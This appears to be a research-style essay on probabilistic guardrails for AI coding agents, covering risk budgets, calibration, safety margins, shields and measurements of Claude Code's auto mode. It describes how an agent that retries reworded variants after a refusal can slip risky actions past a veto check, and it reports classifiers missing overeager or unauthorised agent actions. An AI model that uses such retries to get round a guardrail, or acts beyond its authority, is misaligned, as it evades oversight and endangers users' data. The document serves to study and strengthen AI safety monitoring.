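A bias shared by all the estimates doesn't cancel out, however long the run. Even a shared error that is equally likely to be too high or too low raises the average risk. If a run's estimates are equally likely to be all ten times too high or all ten times too low, an estimated total risk of 1% is really either 0.1% or almost 10%, which averages nearly 5%. Shared bias is therefore a strong objection to risk budgets, unlike independent errors.

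Shared bias can come from one mistaken belief, such as that the database is a test copy, or from training data that contains few disasters. Bengio and colleagues' safety argument for LawZero's predictor doesn't cover this case, because they leave out honest mistakes caused by too little data or computation. They also measure safety against what an ideal reasoner would believe given the data, and that belief may be wrong.

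### How agents select underestimated risks

Errors in the harm estimates can become much more dangerous when the agent chooses among the actions that pass. If it looks for high rewards, it will tend to find actions whose risk the guardrail has underestimated.

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes this effect in ordinary decisions. People who estimate the value of several options and choose the one with the highest estimate will on average be disappointed, even if each estimate is unbiased. Suppose three options are all worth exactly zero, and each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates is 0.85 on average, so the person expects 0.85 from an option worth zero. In a correction to their simulation results, Smith and Winkler (2007) confirm that the disappointment is smaller when the options' true values are further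 apart.

With a veto rule, the error that matters is a risk estimate that is too low. Suppose the threshold is 1%, an action has a true 2% chance of causing harm, and the typical error is again a factor of three. The action passes if its estimate is less than half the true value. If Z is a standard normal variable:

P(pass) = P(Z < ln(0.01/0.02) / ln 3) = P(Z < −0.63) ≈ 26%

When such an action passes, its estimate averages about 0.6%, less than a third of the true risk.

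Now suppose the agent can try five variants of the action, for instance by rewording a command or using another tool, and the guardrail makes an independent error on each. All five fail with probability 0.736^5, or about 22%, so the chance that at least one passes is 78%. More variants can get much riskier actions through:

| True risk of the action | One variant | Five variants | Twenty variants |
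|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 26% | 78% | 99.8% |
| 5% | 7% | 31% | 77% |
| 10% | 2% | 9% | 31% |

The agent only has to keep trying after a refusal, as coding agents commonly do, and doesn't need to intend any deception. Even with a limit of three attempts, as in Pan and colleagues' guardrail, the 2% action would get through 60% of the time if the errors were independent.

Selection can even push the average true hazard above the threshold. Suppose that at every step the agent has a slow option with a hazard of 0.1%, which always passes, and a fast option with a hazard of 2%, which it takes whenever the guardrail allows. If it proposes the fast option once per step, the average true hazard is 0.6%. If it can try five variants, the average is 1.6%, although every allowed action has an estimate below 1%. Over 100 steps, the chance of harm is 45% with one try per step and 80% with five, compared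 with a limit of 63% under the veto rule when estimates are exact.

Independent errors do little damage to a budget, but they make repeated attempts work. If the guardrail made the same error on all five variants, the chance of at least one passing would stay at 26%. The guardrail can get a similar benefit by treating the variants as one action. If it averages the logarithms of the five estimates and applies the result to all of them, the action passes only 8% of the time. If it uses the highest estimate instead, the action passes about 0.1% of the time. The hard part is recognising that two differently written commands are variants of the same action.

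The curse probably hurts the view that weighs risk against benefit the most, because the agent will favour actions whose benefits are overestimated as well as those whose risks are underestimated. Cautious screening should in theory be immune, since the plausible-set bound covers every action the agent could propose. In practice a neural network would have to approximate that bound, and Bengio and colleagues list as an open problem how to ensure that the agent hasn't learned to find loopholes in the estimator. The trusted-policy view does best, because its limit on an agent that picks the best of several plans holds however wrong the estimates are.

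### How well calibrated current models are

Most published tests cover chatbot text, task success or forecasts of events, so they provide little direct evidence about the chance that an agent's next command will destroy something. They do suggest how large the errors can be.

*Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 guard models, which judge whether a user's request or a chatbot's answer is unsafe. Averaged over seven test sets, their calibration errors ranged from 8.75 to 25.8 percentage points. Even the lowest is nearly 900 times the error that turned a 1% risk into 63% in the example above. Qwen3Guard 8B was the best at ranking cases by danger, but its calibration error was still 13.8 points, so good ranking didn't guarantee good probabilities.

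Calibration also varied greatly between kinds of text. One small Granite Guardian model was off by 3 points on a set of chatbot answers and by 65 points on a set of harmless requests that sound alarming, such as how to kill a mosquito. A guardrail that is well calibrated on familiar cases may be badly calibrated when the agent does something new.

A threshold may need adjusting even when the ranking is nearly perfect. *Says Block, Still Acts* (2026) tests probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's internal states. When the researchers moved a probe on a Qwen model from the model's safety judgments to its actions and kept the old threshold, the probe still ranked the cases perfectly but was right only 50% of the time, no better than chance. A new threshold, chosen on 24 examples, raised its accuracy to 97%. This is encouraging for separating clearly safe actions from clearly unsafe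 ones, but 24 examples are too few to determine where a hazard of one in a thousand lies on the probe's scale.

*DreamGuard* shows what can happen without such an adjustment. It raised extra false alarms on three other benchmarks when it reused the thresholds from its original collection of runs unchanged. It had set each threshold by taking the highest score from every safe calibration run and finding the level that only a small share of those scores exceeded. This method limits false alarms over whole runs, which suits the view that guardrails should judge the whole course of action, but it gives no guarantee about missed harm.

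An agent's estimate of its own performance is a poor substitute for an outside check. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) asked agents to predict their success before, during and after a task. Some agents predicted a 77% success rate but succeeded 22% of the time. Asking the agents to look for bugs gave the best calibration. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) likewise finds that agents' stated confidence exceeded their success rate under all three methods tested, possibly because an agent that has committed to an action tends to justify it. The confidence scores were still useful for ranking, which favours using them to decide which actions a human mentor should see over deducting them from a risk budget.

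Models seem to do better at forecasting real events, but the results for probabilities below 10% are far too coarse for a guardrail. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) reports that models seemed fairly well calibrated on events with less than a 10% chance but were overconfident about likely ones. In *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025), which covers 1,367 events, OpenAI's o3 was almost always right when its forecast was below 10% or above 90%. A band from 0 to 10% includes per-action hazards of both one in a million and 5%, and a 5% hazard gives about an even chance of disaster after 14 actions.

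### Rare events in simulated worlds

Real disasters are too rare for researchers to check small probabilities against them, but they can run a simulated world thousands of times. Lee, Merrill and colleagues (2026), in *ForecastBench-Sim*, paused a city simulator and a strategy game, described each situation to 24 models and asked them to forecast what would happen. Then they ran each situation forward 1,000 times with different random numbers to measure the true probabilities. On events that happened in at most 5% of the runs, every model's forecasts were too high on average:

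| | City simulator | Strategy game |
|---|---|---|
| Average true probability | 1.5% | 2% |
| Average forecast, lowest to highest model | 5% to 30% | 13% to 34% |
| Models that beat a constant forecast of 5% | 0 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Models that beat the average frequency in other simulated worlds | 16 of 24 | 9 of 24 |

Overestimates like these would make a veto rule safe, but it would block too many actions. They would be worse for a risk budget, which would run out in a third of the intended time or less. More capable models overestimated less in the city simulator. The models had only a written report of each situation and mostly used low reasoning settings, so better forecasts may well be possible.

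The result is less reassuring than it looks because Lee and colleagues chose events whose true probabilities were low, whereas a guardrail allows actions whose estimated probabilities of harm are low. Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster with limited information will tend to overestimate the probabilities of events chosen for being rare. The same forecaster can underestimate the risk of the actions that an agent selects from those below the threshold. Similarly, estimates in the exploding bandit were mostly cautious overall but frequently too low for the most dangerous arms.

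In the strategy game, the forecasts had a correlation of only 0.19 with the true probabilities, compared with 0.47 for simple averages from other games. On events with an average probability of 98%, even the best model's typical error was about 51 percentage points. If a guardrail's estimates were this uninformative, moving the threshold would do little to separate dangerous actions from harmless ones.

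The models also erred in the dangerous direction by underestimating quantities that grow over time. Lee and colleagues asked them for a number that a growing quantity, such as the count of captured cities, should exceed only 25% of the time. At 150 turns ahead, outcomes exceeded that number 56% of the time. In forecasts of historical measles cases in the United States, outcomes 20 weeks ahead exceeded it 82% of the time. A model might therefore overestimate the chance of a named disaster and still underestimate how far a slowly growing problem will spread. This is a problem for guardrails that forecast whole plans, because harm that builds up over many steps is what they most need to foresee.

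### Adding a safety margin

The simplest protection is to divide the threshold c by k, an upper bound on the factor by which the estimates understate the true hazard. Every action rated below c/k then has a true hazard below c. This works for shared bias as well as random error, provided the bound is right.

If errors are log-normal, no finite bound on them is certain to hold, so the operator has to choose how often the bound may fail. If the typical error is a factor of three, only 1% of estimates are more than 13 times too low. Dividing the 1% threshold by 13 cuts the chance that at least one of five variants of the 2% action passes from 78% to below 1%. But it also blocks 59% of actions with a true hazard of 0.1%, up from 2%. Over 10,000 actions, about 100 estimates would still be more than 13 times too low. For a 99% chance that all 10,000 stay within the bound, the factor has to be about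 185. This supports the cautious-screening view's use of a single allowance for error over the whole run.

A more selective correction is based on Smith and Winkler's remedy for the optimizer's curse, which uses Bayesian methods to adjust each estimate. A guardrail could move its estimate towards the typical risk of similar actions. Suppose commands of a certain kind typically have a hazard of 3%, give or take a factor of three, and the guardrail estimates 0.6% for one of them, with the same typical error. Because the two figures are equally uncertain, they get equal weight on a logarithmic scale. The corrected estimate is √(0.03 × 0.006), or about 1.3%, so the guardrail blocks the command. The correction depends on an accurate figure for similar actions, which may be unknown for a new kind of tool.

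Operators can also correct the scale by comparing scores with outcomes. *NEXUS* (2026) scores agents' plans on nine features, such as length and whether they contain irreversible steps. Fitting a curve from raw scores to observed frequencies cut the calibration error by a factor of about 6.5. *ProbGuard* (2026) instead samples many continuations of the same beginning from a language model and trains the guardrail to predict the share that are unsafe. Neither method shows much about tiny risks. The *NEXUS* test set had about 64 synthetic cases, and two very different pairs of thresholds (0.30 and 0.10, and 0.75 and 0.70) did equally well on the main measure of detection.

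To account for selection, the operator should recalibrate on the actions the agent chose and the guardrail allowed. *Learning What to Skip* (2026) uses a similar procedure to decide when a team of AI agents can skip a step to save money. For each possible threshold, it takes only the cases the threshold would select, counts how many lost quality, and calculates an upper confidence limit on the true rate of loss. A threshold qualifies only if this limit is low enough. If none qualifies, the system never skips that step. With several sources of data, the system can require a threshold to qualify on each one, so that good results on one source don't hide bad results on another.

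A guardrail could use the same procedure with harm in place of lost quality. An operator who tried many thresholds and kept the most permissive one that qualified would again favour thresholds whose harm was underestimated by chance, so the final choice would need a check on fresh data. The agent may also behave differently under a new threshold, in which case the old data would no longer represent the actions it proposes.

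### Three million harmless trials

All of these corrections need data, and tiny risks need a great deal of it. If an action has a probability p of causing harm, the chance of n harmless trials in a row is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper limit on p is the value at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ ln(20)/n ≈ 3/n

After 1,000 trials without harm, the probability of harm per trial could still be as high as 0.3%, at 95% confidence. Lee and colleagues make this point about events that never happened in their 1,000 simulations. To show that the hazard is at most one in a million, an operator needs about three million trials without harm, or about 4.7 million if one harm occurs.

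Cursor's agents made three million tool calls in a few days, but most of those calls would not be relevant trials. If only irreversible actions can destroy records, and they make up 0.8% of calls as in Anthropic's data, collecting three million of them would take 375 million calls, or about nine months at Cursor's rate. The trials also have to be independent and come from the same distribution as the actions in use. A new model, tool or kind of attack can change that distribution, and the old trials then no longer support the limit.

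Estimating risk from whole jobs instead of single actions requires fewer assumptions. Three million harmless actions amount to 300 billing jobs of 10,000 actions each. By the same rule, 300 harmless jobs support a limit of 1% per job, without assuming that the actions within a job are independent or equally risky. The engineers' record of 1,000 safe jobs supported a limit of 0.3% in the same way. This is a considerable advantage for the trusted-policy view and for judging whole courses of action, as long as future jobs resemble past ones. However, a per-job limit doesn't show which of the 10,000 actions the guardrail should block.

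For some harms, researchers need far fewer trials. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) estimates the chance that a language model gives a harmful answer to a particular request. The method samples answers from an unsafe model, which gives harmful answers much more often, and then weights each answer by how much less likely the original model is to give it. If half of the unsafe model's answers are harmful, and each of those is 5,000 times less likely from the original model, the estimate is 0.5/5,000, or one in 10,000. The method can estimate probabilities of about that size with 500 samples, whereas 500 harmless answers from the original model would only support an upper limit of 0.6% on the probability.

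Another method breaks a rare event into stages. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) writes the small probability as a product of larger ones, each conditional on having reached the previous stage. Six stages with a 10% chance each make one in a million, and a few thousand samples may be enough to estimate all six. But the errors also multiply, so if each stage's estimate is 20% too low, the final figure is only about a quarter of the true probability. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) tests a staged method on ten open models and claims accuracy only for the range that could be checked by direct sampling.

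These methods measure how often a model produces a certain kind of output. But whether a command is harmful may depend on facts outside the model, such as whether a table is the only copy of the customer records, and sampling the model more often won't show whether they are true.

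## How much useful work the refusals cost

When nobody fully trusts the harm estimates, the obvious precaution is to lower the threshold. The guardrail then catches more harmful actions but also refuses more harmless ones. How much useful work is lost depends largely on what the agent can do after a refusal. Refusing is also sometimes the most dangerous option.

### The trade-off curve

A false positive is a harmless action that the guardrail blocks, and a false negative is a harmful action that it allows. Lowering the threshold produces more false positives and fewer false negatives. The trade-off curve shows the pair of rates a guardrail has at each threshold. A guardrail that blocked 20% of actions at random would have a false-positive rate of 20% and a false-negative rate of 80%. The two rates always add up to 100% under random blocking, so a guardrail is better than random blocking only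 if its rates add up to less.

Anthropic has published two points on such a curve for Claude Code's auto mode. A fast filter, told to err towards blocking, looks at each action first. If it flags the action, the same model reasons about it at more length and makes the final decision. Anthropic tested the filter alone and the full check in March 2026:

| | Harmless calls blocked (10,000 real calls) | Overeager actions missed (52 real cases) | Data leaks missed (1,000 synthetic cases) |
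|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Full check | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes about 95% of the wrongful blocks, but it lets through about two and a half times as many overeager actions, in which the agent tries to help but goes beyond what the user authorised.

### Wrongful blocks compound too

Let f be the chance that the guardrail blocks a harmless action. If its errors are independent, the chance of at least one wrongful block in T harmless actions is

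1 − (1 − f)^T

This is the formula for cumulative risk at a constant hazard. At a rate of 0.4%, the chance is 33% over 100 actions and 98% over 1,000, and it passes one half at action 173. With the fast filter alone, it passes one half at action 8. (Auto mode doesn't review actions such as reading files, so T here counts only the actions that it does review.)

Over 10,000 reviewed actions, the guardrail would wrongly block the billing agent 40 times on average. Real errors probably cluster, because a guardrail that wrongly blocks one command is likely to block similar ones. Clustering doesn't change the average, but it means more runs would have no wrongful blocks. If the errors are independent, a 95% chance of no wrongful block in 10,000 actions requires a false-positive rate of about one in 200,000.

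*Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) reports that about 10% of recent sessions at the software company Gusto included a block. If each session had about 26 reviewed actions, a false-positive rate of 0.4% per action would be enough to produce that figure. But one of Gusto's engineers said the blocks had made sense, so some were presumably correct.

### What one block costs

If every wrongful block ended the run, an agent facing a 0.4% rate would finish only 1.8% of jobs with 1,000 reviewed actions. If a block costs only a retry, the same job needs about four retries. Most guardrails fall somewhere in between. If the agent can't get past a share r of its wrongful blocks, its chance of finishing is (1 − f × r)^T:

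| Share of wrongful blocks that end the job | 100 actions | 1,000 actions | 10,000 actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 67% | 1.8% | under 0.01% |
| One in ten | 96% | 67% | 1.8% |
| One in a hundred | 99.6% | 96% | 67% |

Auto mode is designed to keep this share low. After blocking an action, it gives the agent the reason and an instruction to look for a safer way to reach the user's goal. Anthropic says the agent usually finds one.

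*Shall We Approve?* (2026) gives two examples where the reason for blocking a command was useful. Its approver reads a report of what a command changes before deciding. In one task, the approver blocked a deployment tool that would have replaced source code with a comment, and the agent copied the files itself. In the other, it blocked a database update that would have dropped three tables, so the agent made a backup and ran only the part that the job required. These examples were selected, so they don't show how often this works. The approver took a median of 3.2 seconds per decision. At that pace, it would add almost nine hours to a run of 10,000 actions.

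An agent has no safer route when the risky step is the job itself. If the law requires a company to permanently delete former customers' records, every way of doing so is irreversible. An agent may also fail to look for another route. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested three coding agents on 128 maintenance tasks with clear instructions. Qwen Code often tried to write to its memory files, was refused and left the task incomplete. It got 49% of the tasks right, compared with 94% for Claude Code and 99% for OpenAI's Codex.

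Auto mode also limits the number of blocks. After three in a row or twenty in total, it hands the decision to the user, and if no user is present, the run ends. The limit is meant to stop an agent that keeps trying to do something the user wouldn't want, but on a long run, wrongful blocks alone can reach it. If 0.4% of reviewed actions are wrongly blocked, the twentieth wrongful block comes after about 5,000 reviewed actions on average, so an unattended billing agent would probably stop halfway through its work. A limit on the share of blocked actions, rather than their number, wouldn't get stricter as runs get longer.

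### When doing nothing is dangerous

A refusal can delay a job or leave it unfinished, and it can also cause the harm that the guardrail is supposed to prevent.

Suppose the billing agent's ageing disk holds the only copy of the customer records and the threshold is 0.1%. Waiting another day carries a 0.5% chance of losing the records, copying them to a new disk carries 0.2%, and repairing the old disk in place carries 2%. All three exceed the threshold, but the veto rule can block only the copy and the repair, because waiting is what happens when the agent does neither. The company therefore takes two and a half times the risk of the copy. If the agent keeps waiting and the daily risk stays the same, the chance of loss reaches 39% after 100 days.

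Raising the threshold to 0.2% would permit the copy, but it would also loosen the check on every other action the agent takes. The limit of twenty blocks is also risky because it can stop an unattended run halfway through a migration.

### Comparing each action with the safest one

Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Probabilistic Shields*, avoid this dead end by dropping the absolute threshold. A shield is a component that removes dangerous actions from the choices open to a learning agent. For each action, their shield calculates the risk of disaster that would remain if the agent behaved as safely as possible afterwards. The action passes if

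risk of the action ≤ M × risk of the safest available action

where M is a number that the operator chooses, such as 2. For the ageing disk, M = 2 gives a limit of 0.4%. The shield permits the copy and blocks the repair. It also blocks waiting, because doing nothing counts as one of the options. The safest action always passes, so the agent always has a permitted action.

Jansen and colleagues tested the shield on the arcade game Pac-Man, in which the player collects dots while ghosts give chase. The shield looked ten steps ahead. These are the results over 300 training games:

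| Maze | Games won without the shield | Games won with it | Average score without | Average score with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 × 7, one ghost | 4% | 84% | −360 | 535 |
| 17 × 6, two ghosts | 4% | 40% | −196 | 254 |
| 17 × 10, three ghosts | 1% | 7% | −221 | −41 |
| 27 × 25, four ghosts | 0% | 0% | −129 | 340 |

In a simulated warehouse, a forklift's success rate rose from 16% to 71% when the shield covered the eight crossings nearest the exit. The refusals improved overall results in both settings because a collision ended the episode and carried a 500-point penalty. But these agents were beginners learning by trial and error, and a competent agent would probably gain much less. In the game with three or four ghosts, ten steps of foresight were too few to keep the player from being surrounded. Jansen and colleagues acknowledge that a shield can also hold an agent back, and suggest loosening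 it whenever progress stalls.

Capping an action's risk at a multiple of the safest option's works badly when the safest option's risk is very low or very high. If doing nothing carries no risk, the cap is zero, and the shield blocks every action with any risk. If the safest option carries a 30% risk, M = 2 permits a 60% risk. An additive cap, which permits actions whose risk is within a fixed amount of the safest option's, avoids both problems and resembles Wagener and colleagues' comparison with a backup policy.

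*Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) combines the two ideas in a shield that applies an absolute threshold as long as at least one action passes it. If none does, the shield permits only actions nearly as safe as the safest one. In the disk example, it would permit the copy and block waiting if the margin were 0.1 percentage points. This seems the most sensible rule for a guardrail whose default action may be unsafe.

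The shield also has to learn the probabilities as it goes. If the risk of an action lies somewhere between 10% and 30% and the limit is 20%, a cautious shield blocks the action and an optimistic one allows it. The cautious shield may never collect the data that would show the action is safe, so its refusals would keep preventing just as much useful work.

### Some acceptable work is always lost

None of these relative rules limits the total risk. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which the safest course carries a 10% risk. At each of two steps, a worse option raises the remaining risk to 19%. A shield with M = 2 allows both worse options, and an agent that takes both faces a total risk of 27.1%.

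They also prove that no shield can keep the total risk within a limit and still permit every way of acting that respects the limit. In their example, chance sends the agent to one of two places with equal probability. In each place it can choose a safe action or one that is certain to cause disaster, and the limit on total risk is 50%. An agent respects the limit if it would choose the dangerous action in at most one of the two places. The shield has information only about the place the agent has reached, so it can't determine what the agent would have done in the other. To stay within the limit, it has to restrict the dangerous action in at least one place, which blocks an agent that would have chosen that action only there and so respected the limit.

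So a guarantee on total risk costs some permissible work even when every probability is exact. Heck and colleagues measured how much in several simulations. Their own shields start by permitting only the safest actions and add others from a record of past behaviour, as long as the total risk stays within the limit. The table gives the share of actions that each shield permitted to a delivery drone that ignores safety when it chooses:

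| Limit on total risk | Shield that accepts no added risk | Additive shield | Shield built from past behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 20.7% | 21.1% | 21.8% |
| 5% | 20.7% | 21.1% | 25.9% |
| 20% | 20.7% | 100%, but total risk is 24% | 65.6% |

Tightening this drone's limit from 20% to 1% removes two-thirds of its permitted actions. A second drone, trained to prefer safe choices, could still take 83% of its actions under the 1% limit. How many actions a strict limit blocks therefore depends heavily on the agent, and it blocks few if the agent rarely proposes risky ones.

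### Auto mode compared with human approval

For most coding agents, the alternative to an automatic check is a person who clicks "approve", which also slows the work because the agent has to wait for every answer. Vorwerck reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions in auto mode than under the previous default. According to Anthropic, business customers who use auto mode also complete about 25% more code changes, although these may be the keenest users, who were already more productive.

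Auto mode became available as a preview in March 2026. Anthropic's launch post, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, warned that the classifier might allow some risky actions and occasionally block harmless ones. By 12 November, auto mode was the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). Scripted sessions still start with manual approval.

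The March error rates come from Anthropic's own tests on its employees' work. The 17% miss rate represents about nine misses in 52 actions, and with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The sample also includes only actions that an employee had refused or that someone had flagged afterwards, so it leaves out dangerous actions that nobody noticed. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it.

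Before making auto mode the default, Anthropic compared it with human reviewers. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. They knew that someone was evaluating them but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the text of one approval prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 143 times (13.6%), and the classifier blocked the same commands 937 times (89%). Anthropic's figures for the disagreements give the full breakdown:

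| Who stopped the command | Cases |
|---|---|
| Classifier and tester | 137 |
| Classifier only | 800 |
| Tester only | 6 |
| Neither | 110 |

Having a person approve every action on top of the classifier would have raised the share caught only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

Human attention also faded as the prompts added up. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate didn't change. This is a serious problem for any plan that relies on a person to approve each step of a long run. In ordinary use, people approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans Claude presents. Some of those rejections surely have nothing to do with safety, but people may still be more useful for judging a whole course of action than single commands.

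The comparison probably makes the classifier look somewhat better than it is. The testers worked in a test environment and had no code or data of their own to lose. The commands were clearly dangerous, whereas the misses in the March test mostly depended on whether the user had consented. Anthropic also designed the study and sells the product.

A second comparison used real sessions from May and June 2026 that Anthropic's safety systems had already flagged. A model graded them and found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. But users choose the mode, and Vorwerck quotes an engineer who goes back to manual review when working on production systems, where mistakes do the most damage. If many users do this, manual sessions would contain more serious harm even if people and the classifier were equally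 good at stopping it.

Anthropic commissioned outside firms to test auto mode against deliberate attacks. After two weeks of work with Apollo Research, an AI safety company, the classifier's miss rate on synthetic attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Trajectory Labs tried 72 attacks ten times each on three Claude models in auto mode, and none succeeded. That result is little evidence of how well auto mode's check works, because only 0.09% of the attacks on the latest models succeeded on average without it.

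### When the user's permission is unclear

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) independently tested auto mode on harder cases, using 128 scenarios in which the user's aim was clear but the limits of the agent's authority were not. Across 253 actions, auto mode blocked 19.0% of those that exceeded the agent's authority and 19.8% of those that didn't, so on these tasks its blocks were no more informative than random ones. The paper stresses that its results aren't comparable with Anthropic's 17%, which comes from ordinary work.

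Yang and colleagues ran the same scenarios on a newer version in November. Claude Code's check missed 13 of 24 unauthorised actions and wrongly blocked 19 of 52 authorised ones. In a repeat test, switching to a stronger model, Claude Opus 5.5, reduced the misses from 10 to 1. But the new model had refused to give a verdict in every case that reached the second stage, and Claude Code treats a missing verdict as a block. On a separate set of 224 authorised actions, wrongful blocks rose from 23 to 134. The change had reduced misses at the expense of more wrongful blocks, without making the check better at telling authorised actions from unauthorised ones.

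What moved the whole curve was a sentence added to each request, stating which objects the agent was allowed to change. The three products then judged the same recorded actions again:

| Check | Unauthorised actions missed, before and after | Authorised actions blocked, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% → 8% | 42% → 2% |
| Codex | 92% → 20–26% | 10% → 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% → 20% | 29% → 2% |

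The reason is that 132 of the 143 unauthorised actions broke a rule that appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the agent's tools had returned, so a check could not reliably detect the violation. Stating the rules also helped the agents, which proposed no unauthorised actions in 384 new runs.

This is the best evidence so far that a guardrail can reduce both missed harm and lost work. But the result depends on complete rules, which Yang and colleagues took from the benchmark's answer key. Real users will leave things out of their rules, and the study didn't test incomplete or mistaken rules.

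Willison (2026), in *Auto mode for Claude Code*, prefers a sandbox to a classifier because a model's decisions can vary. The sandbox restricts files and network connections by fixed rules, so it adds no random refusals over a long run. However, any job that needs access outside the sandbox can't go ahead until someone changes the settings.

### From miss rates to long runs

A miss rate describes what happens once the agent has proposed something harmful. The risk over a whole run also depends on how often it does so, which is the base rate. If a share b of proposed actions is harmful and the check misses a share m of those, then

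chance of at least one harmful action = 1 − (1 − b × m)^T

Take b as one in 10,000 and m as 11%, the classifier's miss rate in the August study. Over 10,000 actions, the chance is about 10%. The table shows how the answer changes with the base rate, assuming that the errors are independent:

| Share of proposed actions that are harmful | No check | Human approval (misses 86.4%) | Classifier that misses 17% | Classifier that misses 11% |
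|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 82% | 67% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 63% | 58% | 16% | 10% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 9.5% | 8.3% | 1.7% | 1.1% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1.0% | 0.9% | 0.2% | 0.1% |

Moving down one row matters more than replacing human approval with the better classifier. None of these tests measured the base rate, which surely varies between agents and jobs. Repeated attempts after a refusal would also raise the effective miss rate, as in the earlier example of five variants.

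We can't infer the base rate of harmful actions from the number of blocks either. If one action in 10,000 is harmful, a check with a 0.4% false-positive rate and an 11% miss rate produces about 40 wrongful blocks and 0.9 correct ones in 10,000 actions, or about 45 wrongful blocks for every correct one.

The base rate also determines whether a stricter setting is worthwhile. Over 10,000 actions, Anthropic's fast filter alone would make about 850 wrongful blocks, compared with 40 for the full check. At a base rate of one in 10,000, it would let through 0.066 harmful actions on average, compared with 0.17 for the full check. That is about 7,800 extra wrongful blocks for each additional harmful action prevented. If each block takes one minute, the agent loses 130 hours, which is reasonable for saving a customer database but not for avoiding a broken test suite. The delay falls to 13 hours at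 a base rate of one in 1,000 and rises to 1,300 hours at one in 100,000. These figures assume that the agent recovers from every block. If one wrongful block in a hundred ends a job, the 7,800 blocks would also end 78 jobs.
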